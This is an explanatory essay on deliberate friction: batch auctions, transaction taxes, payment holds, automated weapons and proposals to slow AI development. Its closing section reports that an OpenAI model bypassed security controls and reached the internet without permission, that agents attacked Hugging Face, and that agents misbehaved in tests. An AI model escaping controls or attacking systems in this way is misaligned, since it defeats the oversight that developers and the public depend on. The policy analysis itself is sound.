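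Du and Zhu (2016), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, studied a different drawback of frequent auctions. In their model, traders know that their own orders move the price, so a fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares offers only some of them in each auction, and offers fewer still if the next auction is a second away instead of a minute. The extra auctions do not make up for this caution, so shares take longer to reach the people who value them most. But when auctions are infrequent, traders have to wait longer to react to news.

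If news arrives on a schedule, as company results do, and all traders start out alike, it is best to hold one auction immediately after each announcement. If news arrives at random, the market should hold at least (*n*α/2 − 1/3) · μ auctions in a given period. Here *n* is the number of traders, μ is the number of news items in that period, and α is at most 1 and falls as adverse selection gets worse.

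For the E-Mini future, Du and Zhu counted 9,840 participants a day and set α at 1. With about 163 relevant news articles a day, the formula gives about 800,000 auctions over a 23-hour trading day, or one every tenth of a second. If every price change counts as news, the interval falls to half a millisecond. They made the same calculation for 146 American shares, and the table shows their results with α at 0.9.

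| Share | Estimated participants a day | Best interval if every price change is news | Best interval if only market-wide news articles count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10,950 | 0.1 milliseconds | 29 milliseconds |
| Middle of the sample | 2,731 | 28 milliseconds | 118 milliseconds |
| Slowest tenth of the sample | 101 | 45 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Slowest share | 6 | Nearly three hours | About a minute |

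The participant figures for the larger shares are rough. Du and Zhu multiplied the number of Nasdaq firms trading each share by 50, which they chose so that the busiest shares would have about as many participants as the E-Mini. They warn readers to trust only the order of magnitude. They also leave out what firms spend on racing one another, the cost that frequent batch auctions are meant to remove, so their result for Apple does not support continuous trading as exchanges now run it.

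### Why the estimates are so far apart

Other models add or remove costs and get very different answers. Jusselin, Mastrolia and Rosenbaum (2019), in *Optimal auction duration*, pointed out that Fricke and Gerig's model has no market orders, which are orders to trade at whatever price is available. In a long auction, these can pile up on the buy or sell side and push the price away from the true value. With market orders included, the paper estimated the best duration for 77 shares on Euronext, a European exchange group. Its abstract gives two to ten minutes, and its introduction gives one to five. Continuous trading, which the model treats as an auction of zero length, usually did worse, but only moderately. The model leaves out arbitrage.

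Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, concluded that auctions at any interval are worse than continuous trading, because they make even the most urgent traders wait. The loss is the average cost of waiting per unit of time, times half the interval, times the number of traders. This is the waiting term of the bank's formula, halved because orders arrive throughout the interval. If auctions run every tenth of a second, a trader who would pay £1,000 to avoid an hour's wait loses only about 1.4 pence on average. The model also includes the risk that an auction leaves an order unfilled, but not the money firms spend on speed.

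The right delay also depends on its purpose. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan took the orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions. Holding an auction every second hardly changed trades and prices, but holding one every minute made crashes much less severe. A tenth of a second might therefore be long enough to stop a race but much too short to soften a crash. The calculation keeps the orders fixed, although traders facing a one-minute wait would probably send different ones.

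Zhu (2017), in *Flash Crash Seven Years on*, advised regulators who want slower trading to start with small companies, whose shares have few investors and little news. But when Taiwan switched from five-second auctions to continuous trading in 2020, small and medium-sized companies gained most in liquidity and price efficiency, while the largest gained little in efficiency, according to a study described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Taiwan's five-second interval was within the range that Du and Zhu's calculation would suggest for many small shares, so I would not slow small-company trading based on their model alone.

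An exchange may be able to deal with cautious traders without slowing down. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) describes Duffie and Zhu's proposal to add sessions in which traders exchange shares at a fixed price. Because a large order cannot move that price, a fund has no reason to sell in small pieces.

### Costs the formula leaves out

The bank's formula assigns the same cost to every hour of waiting, but a delay can do much more harm to someone managing a risk. Suppose a fund sells £1 million of shares and plans to buy others with the money, but its purchase is delayed for a day. If share prices typically move by 1.26% a day, the fund stands to gain or lose about £12,600. Du and Zhu assume the cost of holding an unwanted position rises with the square of its size, so a position twice as large costs four times as much per hour. Markets also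 tend to move most when something has gone wrong, which may be when software delays the most transactions.

A delay based on average costs can also be too long for urgent payments. Suppose each hour of waiting costs £500 for ten of the 100,000 payments, perhaps because a hospital wants a deposit. Including them shortens the best delay only from 7.8 hours to 7.0, and each of the ten customers still loses about £3,500. Exempting urgent payments would save about £37,000 in total. But fraudsters would claim emergencies too, and the exemption would cost more than it saved if about 4% of the fraud went through it. Repairs need a similar exemption because delaying them can prolong the damage, as happened at Compound.

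Criminals also learn which payments the bank holds. If the riskiest 5% of payments accounted for 95% of the fraud loss, and a quarter of that fraud moved to payments the bank releases immediately, the cost of holding only the riskiest payments would rise from £58,000 to £295,000. If the bank also held the other payments for two hours, the cost would be £135,000, even before it adjusted its delays. A bank could also vary its rules at random, as some exchanges vary the timing of their auctions. Markets Media reported that Turquoise, a trading platform of the London Stock Exchange, ran auctions at random intervals of five to ten seconds for busy shares and up to 45 seconds for quieter ones, to make the auctions harder for aggressive traders to target.

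The formula gives the right delay only if it includes everyone's costs. A bank that pays a tenth of the fraud losses would choose 3.2 hours, and the total cost to everyone would be £232,000 instead of £98,000. If it paid 2% or less, it would choose no delay at all. A bank that bears all the fraud losses but only a tenth of the cost of its customers' waiting would hold payments for 12.4 hours, at a total cost of £126,000. The same problem arises when an AI agent publishes confidential records. The people named in them are not party to the transaction, so the agent's owner may leave their losses out of *L*.

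## Why is friction evaded, and what makes it hold?

A bank that pays only part of the fraud losses will choose too short a delay. Competition can make it drop the delay altogether, even if every bank would earn more by keeping one.

### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose two payment companies each earn £10 million a month, and each holds large purchases for an hour so that customers can cancel fraudulent ones. If one drops the hold, it pays £3 million a month more for fraud but takes £5 million a month of business from its rival, because some customers want to pay at once. If both drop it, neither gains business and both pay for the extra fraud.

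| One company's monthly profit | Rival keeps the hold | Rival drops the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the hold | £10 million | £5 million |
| Company drops the hold | £12 million | £7 million |

Dropping the hold earns a company £2 million more whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn £7 million each instead of £10 million.

They may avoid this outcome if each expects the other to retaliate. A company that drops the hold gains £2 million a month until its rival copies it, and then earns £3 million a month less than before. Over five years, ignoring interest, the move pays only if the rival takes more than three years to respond. Two companies that watch each other could therefore keep their holds without a contract. This would be harder for twenty companies, because each would hardly notice the business it lost to a single defector. A newcomer has no profits to protect,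 so it can start without a hold.

The table also depends on how many customers want speed. If only £2 million of business moved, a company that dropped the hold would earn £9 million, so both companies would keep it. Some customers might prefer the safer company.

### How exchanges earn money from speed

Stock exchanges face a similar dilemma, except that each is tempted to add friction rather than avoid it. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation: Will the Market Fix the Market?* that a single exchange would gain by adopting batch auctions, but that exchanges would all lose if they all adopted them.

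Under American rules, any exchange can trade almost any listed share, and brokers can easily compare prices. An exchange that charges more for trades soon loses orders, so fees are tiny. In 2015 the average fee was $0.0001 a share for each side, or one cent on 100 shares.

Exchanges earn several times as much by selling speed, in the form of fast price feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. They can charge a lot for this because a computer next to Nasdaq's doesn't help in a race on the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq once sold four grades of connection, the most expensive of which was about two microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much. Budish and colleagues estimated from company filings that the three largest exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from speed in 2015. Assuming growth of 10% a year, they estimated $1.3 billion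 to $1.5 billion for 2022.

In one model, the exchanges receive only a small part of what traders win by sniping. A fast trading firm can take its business to another exchange, which limits what any exchange can charge for speed. With three exchanges and ten fast firms, the exchanges together receive less than a sixth of the winnings. If sniping earns $100 million a year, each exchange might get $5 million.

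| What the three exchanges do | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| All trade continuously | About $5 million each |
| One holds batch auctions | More than $90 million for that exchange, nothing for the others |
| Two or three hold batch auctions | Nothing for any of them |

If only one exchange runs auctions, it wins all the trading because its market makers don't have to charge for the risk of sniping. It can take most of this saving as a trading fee and still offer investors a better price. When a second exchange copies it, competition drives both exchanges' fees to zero, and nobody pays for fast connections any more.

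The first exchange to change therefore needs a long lead over its rivals. At 5% interest, $5 million a year forever is worth $100 million today, while $90 million a year is worth about $88 million if it lasts one year and about $171 million if it lasts two. In this example, the change pays only if rivals take more than about 14 months to copy it. A patent would not provide that time, because the auction design is already in the public domain. So exchanges can all keep continuous trading without agreeing to do so.

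### A push from the regulator

Budish and colleagues think a regulator could break this deadlock without ordering every exchange to change. It could forbid imitation for a year or two, as the American drug regulator does for some medicines that companies cannot patent. It could also lower the cost of starting an exchange, since a newcomer has no speed revenue to lose. IEX raised more than $100 million before it won approval as an exchange in 2016.

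In 2019 the SEC invited new market designs for shares that rarely trade, naming batch auctions as one possibility. It said that if an exchange introduced a new design, it might stop other exchanges from trading the shares of companies listed there. But according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the major exchanges had still not adopted frequent batch auctions.

Investors could pay for such an exchange themselves. But sniping costs each of them only about half a basis point, which is too little to make organising worthwhile, while the fast firms and exchanges share billions of dollars a year.

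The model explains the low trading fees and the lack of change well, but its prediction that a single auction exchange would win all the trading is much less certain. It assumes auctions less than a millisecond apart, so that brokers hardly notice the wait. Even that interval could be long enough to stop most sniping. If auctions ran every half a millisecond, a firm that got news 10 microseconds early could exploit that lead only 2% of the time. But the model also assumes that investors' orders always go to the best price after fees, and brokers may have other priorities.

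Cboe has run periodic auctions on its BYX exchange under the approval it won in 2021. Cboe's *Market Metrics that Matter* (2026) reports growing use of them, but all of Cboe's exchanges combined had only 9.8% of American share trading in February 2026. These figures are a poor test of the theory, since Budish and colleagues say the BYX design prevents only some sniping.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange had a different reason to prefer continuous trading. Volume rose after it switched, which brought in more fees. In America, where trading fees are close to zero, volume matters to exchanges mostly because it makes fast connections worth buying.

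### Customers who choose the slower exchange

IEX delays every order by 350 microseconds, and it has still gained customers.

| Period | Share of all American share trading | Share of trading on exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 1.7% or less | Not published |
| Mid-2025 | 2.6% | Not published |
| December 2025 | About 3% | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 8.6% |

The figures for mid-2025 and 2026 come from IEX, whose president gave the 6% in Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025). The 2024 figure follows from IEX's statement that its share grew by more than half in a year. The 3% is based on the assumption that about half of all trading takes place on exchanges.

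The delay alone can't explain this growth, because IEX had it for eight years before its share began to rise quickly. Basar (2025), in *IEX Grows Displayed Market Share*, reports that trading in IEX's displayed orders tripled from June 2024, after the exchange introduced new pricing tiers. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) shows IEX losing share noticeably in June 2026. Cboe is a competitor, but it was reporting market-wide trading volumes. Still, IEX's record shows that a short delay need not drive customers away if the pricing is attractive.

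European investors have also moved towards some slower ways of trading. Aldridge cites a review by the European markets regulator, which found that continuous trading on open order books declined between 2022 and 2025. Closing auctions and frequent batch auctions grew, but so did trading with dealers who fill customers' orders themselves. Investors may therefore have avoided the open order book for reasons other than speed.

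### Sweden taxes its brokers

Transaction taxes have the longest record of any friction that countries have adopted alone. They add a cost instead of a delay, but traders can avoid either by trading elsewhere.

From January 1984, Sweden taxed the buyer and the seller of shares 0.5% each, and in July 1986 it doubled the rate. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, explain that the government needed revenue and many people resented the high pay in finance. The tax applied to trades through Swedish brokers, so foreign investors could avoid it by using a broker in London. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that a large proportion of trading moved to London after the 1986 increase. The tax did not make share prices less volatile.

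Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, measured how much of the trading in large Swedish companies took place in Stockholm instead of London or New York.

| | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on buying and later selling | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% until December | None |
| Stockholm's share, all shares | 61% | 57% | 56% | 52% | 56% |
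| Stockholm's share, shares open to foreigners | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 50% |

Trading in shares open to foreigners returned to Stockholm most clearly, as one would expect if foreigners had avoided the tax most. But the overall recovery was small, and Sweden also lifted its controls on moving money abroad during these years, so the tax may not explain the whole decline. The table also starts after the largest tax rise, so it doesn't show how much trading had already left.

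Tax payments provide more direct evidence. A group of large American investors paid 1.36% in tax on a purchase and sale of Swedish shares in 1987, about two-thirds of the official rate. By 1990 they paid 0.26%, although the official rate had not changed. Swedish investors could not avoid the tax so easily, because they had to pay a heavy tax to move money offshore, and many seem to have traded less instead.

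In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds at much lower rates. The tax on buying and selling a bond with more than five years to run was only 0.03%. In the first week, bond trading was about 85% below its level in the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was down by about 98%.

Traders could avoid Sweden's bond tax without leaving the country by switching from futures to forward-rate agreements, untaxed private contracts that fix a future interest rate. By mid-1989 these had the same expiry dates as the futures they replaced. The finance ministry had expected 1,500 million kronor a year from the tax and received about 50 million. Sweden abolished the tax on bonds in April 1990 and the last of the taxes on shares in December 1991.

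Bonds thus reacted more strongly than shares, even though the tax on bonds was far smaller. The size of a friction matters less than the cost of the nearest substitute, and two banks can replace a bond trade with a forward contract for almost nothing.

### Taxes that follow the share

Since August 2012 France has taxed trades in the shares of large French companies. The tax does not cover shares of smaller French companies or foreign companies on the same exchange, so researchers can compare taxed and untaxed shares, which they could not do in Sweden.

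*The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity and volatility* made this comparison and found that the tax reduced trading but had no significant effect on volatility or price impact. In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, Colliard and Hoffmann (2017) found that the lower volume did make shares harder to trade. They also found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, which is roughly what Tobin wanted from a currency tax.

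Researchers disagree about how much trading fell. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) summarises earlier studies as finding a lasting drop of at least 10%. Colliard and Hoffmann found a drop of about 20% among shares that were harder to trade, and no significant long-run drop among the easiest. In their own analysis, Eichfelder, Noack and Noth found that trading had already reacted before the tax began, and that most of the effect was short-lived. If investors brought purchases forward to July, trading in August would have been low even without any lasting change.

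Britain's stamp duty has lasted much longer. It dates from 1694 and was still in force in 2016, according to *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* (2016). Campbell and Froot describe it as a tax on registration, the legal transfer of ownership of a British share. A buyer in New York who uses an American broker therefore still has to pay 0.5% to own the share. The American investors who had learned to avoid the Swedish tax paid close to the full rate in Britain.

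Investors can avoid stamp duty if they don't need to own the share. In 1993, futures were exempt, and options were taxed only when the owner used them to buy shares. An investor could also buy an American depositary receipt, a certificate that represents a British share held by a bank and can be traded without registration. Britain charged 1.5% when a share was deposited in exchange for a receipt, so a receipt saved tax only if the share changed hands several times afterwards. Even so, receipts accounted for 16% of the combined trading in British shares and receipts in late 1992.

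The duty nevertheless raised £830 million in 1992–93, roughly three-quarters of what a 0.5% charge on all London trading in British shares would have raised. Estimates of how strongly investors respond to costs suggest that turnover would have been more than twice as high without the duty.

Automated trading should make evasion easier. Coelho, who studied the French and Italian taxes, found that electronic markets respond far more strongly to a transaction cost than markets where people traded on a floor. A program can compare the cost of every available route each time it trades, whereas a fund manager in 1986 had to find a broker in London.

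### What makes friction hold

Someone gains by evading a rule if

*g* > *e* + *p* · *F*

where *g* is the gain from going faster or avoiding the cost, *e* is the cost of the cheapest way round the rule, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty. For the two payment companies, *g* was £2 million a month. If a regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine for a month without the hold has to exceed £20 million.

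A rule can raise *e* by applying at a point that everyone has to pass.

| Friction | Where it applies | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish share tax | Swedish brokers | Brokers in London |
| Swedish bond tax | Bonds, bills and their futures | Private contracts |
| British stamp duty | Transfer of ownership | Futures, options and depositary receipts |
| Speed bump at one exchange | Orders sent to that exchange | Other exchanges and private dealers |
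| American price bands and market-wide halts | Every place that trades American shares | Trading outside regular hours |

A mandatory checkpoint also has to cover close substitutes for the activity it controls. In 2025, 50.6% of American share trading took place off the exchanges, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), so a halt that covered only exchanges would miss about half the market. The American halts stop trading in both shares and index futures, unlike the pause of May 2010, which stopped futures while shares kept falling.

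An exchange that stayed open during a market-wide halt would receive orders from panicked sellers across the country, so it would gain enormously from evading the halt. The halts hold because trades are public and the exchange would be caught within seconds. Germany's noon rule for petrol stations is just as easy to check, but thousands of stations have broken it and the fines have been small.

The remaining way to make a friction last is to reduce *g*. In the model of exchange competition, once two exchanges held batch auctions, no other exchange would gain by returning to continuous trading, because it would offer investors worse prices. The auctions would then last without enforcement. A transaction tax never becomes stable in this way, because the saving from avoiding it doesn't shrink over time.

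People can also evade a rule by acting before it applies. Much of the fall in Swedish futures trading happened before the bond tax began, similar to the early withdrawals from money-market funds. A rule that gives notice of a restriction has to leave people little reason to act before it starts.

### Longer hours and faster settlement

Exchanges and regulators have meanwhile been removing other pauses. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, a new exchange that planned to trade shares for 23 hours a day on weekdays, and in March 2025 Nasdaq announced plans for round-the-clock weekday trading. An exchange that closes at night loses overnight orders to one that stays open, so competition pushes exchanges to extend their hours.

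The overnight close gives people time to read company news and engineers time to repair systems. Trading at night could also escape some of the existing friction, because regulators wrote the American price bands and market-wide halts for the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Unless regulators extend these rules, the longest pauses will not cover the hours when the fewest people are watching.

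In May 2024 American markets shortened another pause by cutting settlement time, the period between a share trade and the final exchange of money and shares, from two business days to one. The European Union and Britain plan to follow in October 2027. Faster settlement reduces the risk that a trading firm fails before it pays, but it also leaves staff less time to find a mistaken trade before the shares and money change hands. The SEC set the new limit for all brokers at once, so no firm could keep the longer period, either to gain an advantage or as a precaution.

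## Can rival armed forces and AI developers agree to go slower?

The SEC can set rules for every American broker, but no regulator has authority over the armed forces of rival countries. AI companies answer to their own governments, but those governments are rivals too. Each party can therefore slow down safely only if the others agree to do the same and it can check whether they are complying.

### How a battle could start in seconds

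In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", the military counterpart of the 2010 stock market flash crash. If two armed forces put automated weapons close together, each side's software could react to the other's and turn a small incident into a battle before any commander understood it. A stock exchange can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades, but nobody can halt both sides in a battle or undo the sinking of a ship.

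In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that something as trivial as a glint of sunlight that software mistakes for a rocket flame could trigger escalation between opposing autonomous weapons. Each side can test its own weapons but not how they behave against the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret.

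Suppose two fleets of armed drones each respond two seconds after an attack, firing 1.5 shots for every shot received. After one accidental shot, the twelfth return volley exceeds 100 shots, 24 seconds later. If each side waited ten seconds instead, reaching that volley would take two minutes. If each side fired only 0.8 shots for every shot received, the fighting would die out after about five shots in total. As in the electricity market with shopping agents, weakening each response stops the escalation, while delaying it only gives people time to intervene.

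There has never been a flash war, in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. Limited ammunition would also constrain one. The known accidents are smaller. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, but nobody fired back because the victims were on the same side.

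Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed in 2021 that governments agree on rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles. Their model was the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks on each other. Such rules make an accidental first shot less likely. They are also easier to accept than a limit on speed because they don't slow either side down in a war.

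### Nuclear weapons and missile defence

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no detailed rules or inspections, but it may hold anyway, because neither country has much to gain by breaking it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and submarines at sea could strike back later, so a president does not need software that decides in seconds.

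Half an hour is enough for a person to catch a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

A missile that flies at 900 metres a second and comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship hits it 22 seconds later. If the crew needs 30 seconds to identify the missile and get permission to fire, they will be too late. Navies therefore let some defensive guns fire on their own, and any government that gave this up alone would risk its sailors' lives.

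China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries, the Atlantic Council analyst Kitsch Liao told Voice of America in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

The objection that a slower side may lose is strong for missile defence but much weaker for starting an attack, because the attacker chooses the moment and can usually spare a minute. A rule could let software shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any strike on a crewed ship, an aircraft or a country's territory. Crews could still defend themselves, but software could not escalate from defence to counter-attack without a person's approval.

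Donald Trump and Xi Jinping moved some way towards a rule that humans should be involved in military AI decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave two versions of what they had agreed. The Straits Times reported both in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would cover a ship's automatic gun.

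No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

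### AI that helps to build AI

AI developers face a slower loop that could speed itself up. A new model writes code and runs experiments for its developers, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, where a system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says AI has not reached this point and may never do so.

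Parts of the work already run without people. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computing task. The model proposed a design, an automatic evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, a project would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way,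 AI would have to do half the work in no time. The speedup could exceed 1.35 because AI also speeds up work that people lead, but experiments still have to wait for computer chips. The rapid rise in Claude's share is therefore more worrying than the current pace.

### From a dropped pledge to a call for law

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that pauses alone is in the same position as the payment company that keeps its hold when its competitors do not.

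In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that the world lacked these tools and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

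Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He gave two reasons for urgency: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He proposed that

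- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's,
- companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, with government help, and
- democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

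In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. Both pauses followed problems inside the company, so they show that a developer will stop after a scare, but not that it will slow down in advance.

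On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model, the longest and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

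The delay was limited. Smaller research projects went on, and Anthropic released two new frontier models that same month, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno noted. Still, Anthropic chose to wait, though it had said in February that it would not pause without a clear lead. A company gives up far less by waiting a fixed six weeks than by pausing indefinitely, and Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement.

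### What a waiting period would do

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to stop the training or release of models that lack matching safeguards. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Safety research with the new model may continue during the wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

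Researchers can carry on with the old AI model while they wait to use a new one. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by *w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Time lost to a 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
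| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule barely slows development while AI helps only a little, and slows it more as the loop gets stronger, which is when people most need time. Two weeks may still be too short to find a fault, since OpenAI took 54 days to stop its tests after a team first saw its agents misbehave. Companies could also weaken the rule by improving a model through many updates, each too small to count as a much more capable model, or by labeling capability research as safety research.

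OpenAI responded a few hours later with an essay proposing a limit on capability instead of time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise in steps, and a company would have to prove its safeguards before each one. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* explains that OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, making results hard to compare. The essay did not specify who would enforce the cap.

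### Those who reject a slowdown

Trump opposes rules that he says would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology" and wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition regulator, has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC is nevertheless investigating several AI companies.

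Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, rejected Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News observes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. The companies calling for a slower pace also have a financial interest, because each new model costs more than the last and a slower race would make it easier for them to turn a profit. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, similarly says of Anthropic's earlier support for an option to pause that a pause is convenient for a company whose revenue would keep coming in.

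The suspicion is reasonable, but the danger could still be real. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public and many voters distrust the companies. Amodei's outline also leaves states free to pass stricter laws and keeps companies liable for the harm they cause, terms that a firm seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for.

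Others think the proposals are far too weak. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, AI brings great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would know that it could no longer build AI safely. The second point matters more, because Amodei has promised to stop in that case, and keeping the promise depends on Anthropic recognizing when that happens.

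### What each agreement would have to verify

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The one-page accord commits them to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a review committee of the board. It has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord could reveal whether a company monitors its models properly, but it doesn't limit how fast companies build them.

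The AI dialogue between the United States and China, which Trump and Xi agreed to in September, doesn't commit either country to going slower. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models and would have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Washington also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in November.

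| Agreement or proposal | What somebody would have to check | Who can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | That no software can order a launch | Each country, for itself only |
| Humans in major military operations, 2026 | What counts as major, and that a person really decided | Nobody, since no text defines it |
| White House accord | That controls exist and work | Auditors whom the companies hire |
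| Anthropic's six-week delay | That no large training run has started | Evaluators inside the company, if they see enough |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | When a model was ready, and what researchers used it for | The same evaluators, if a law passes |
| OpenAI's cap on capability | How capable each company's models are, on one scale | Nobody, until companies share a test |
| A slower pace in both the US and China | The size and purpose of training runs abroad | Nobody |

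Weapons are hard to check because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software an hour after an inspection. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested a partial remedy in 2013. Each country would record who ordered every attack, keep the record secret, and give an international body a short code computed from it. If another country later complained, the accused would have to produce the record, and a matching code would prove that nobody had altered it since. This could expose a violation afterwards but would not prevent one, and a country losing a war might refuse to cooperate.

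Embedded evaluators are the most practical start for AI companies. Amodei compares them to officials who work inside large banks. But according to Mowshowitz, evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see the record of which model ran which experiment can't confirm that the company kept a waiting period.

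Companies that agree on a slower pace may break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether they would. A statute would remove that doubt and bind companies that never joined the agreement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto bills they pass.

A law in one country still would not bind developers in another. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are easier to find than software on a drone. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might tell the difference. The chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model, and the developer would have to show inspectors a training history that matched the snapshots. This would require trustworthy recording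 software on the chips, a register of the chips' owners, and inspectors whom both governments let in.
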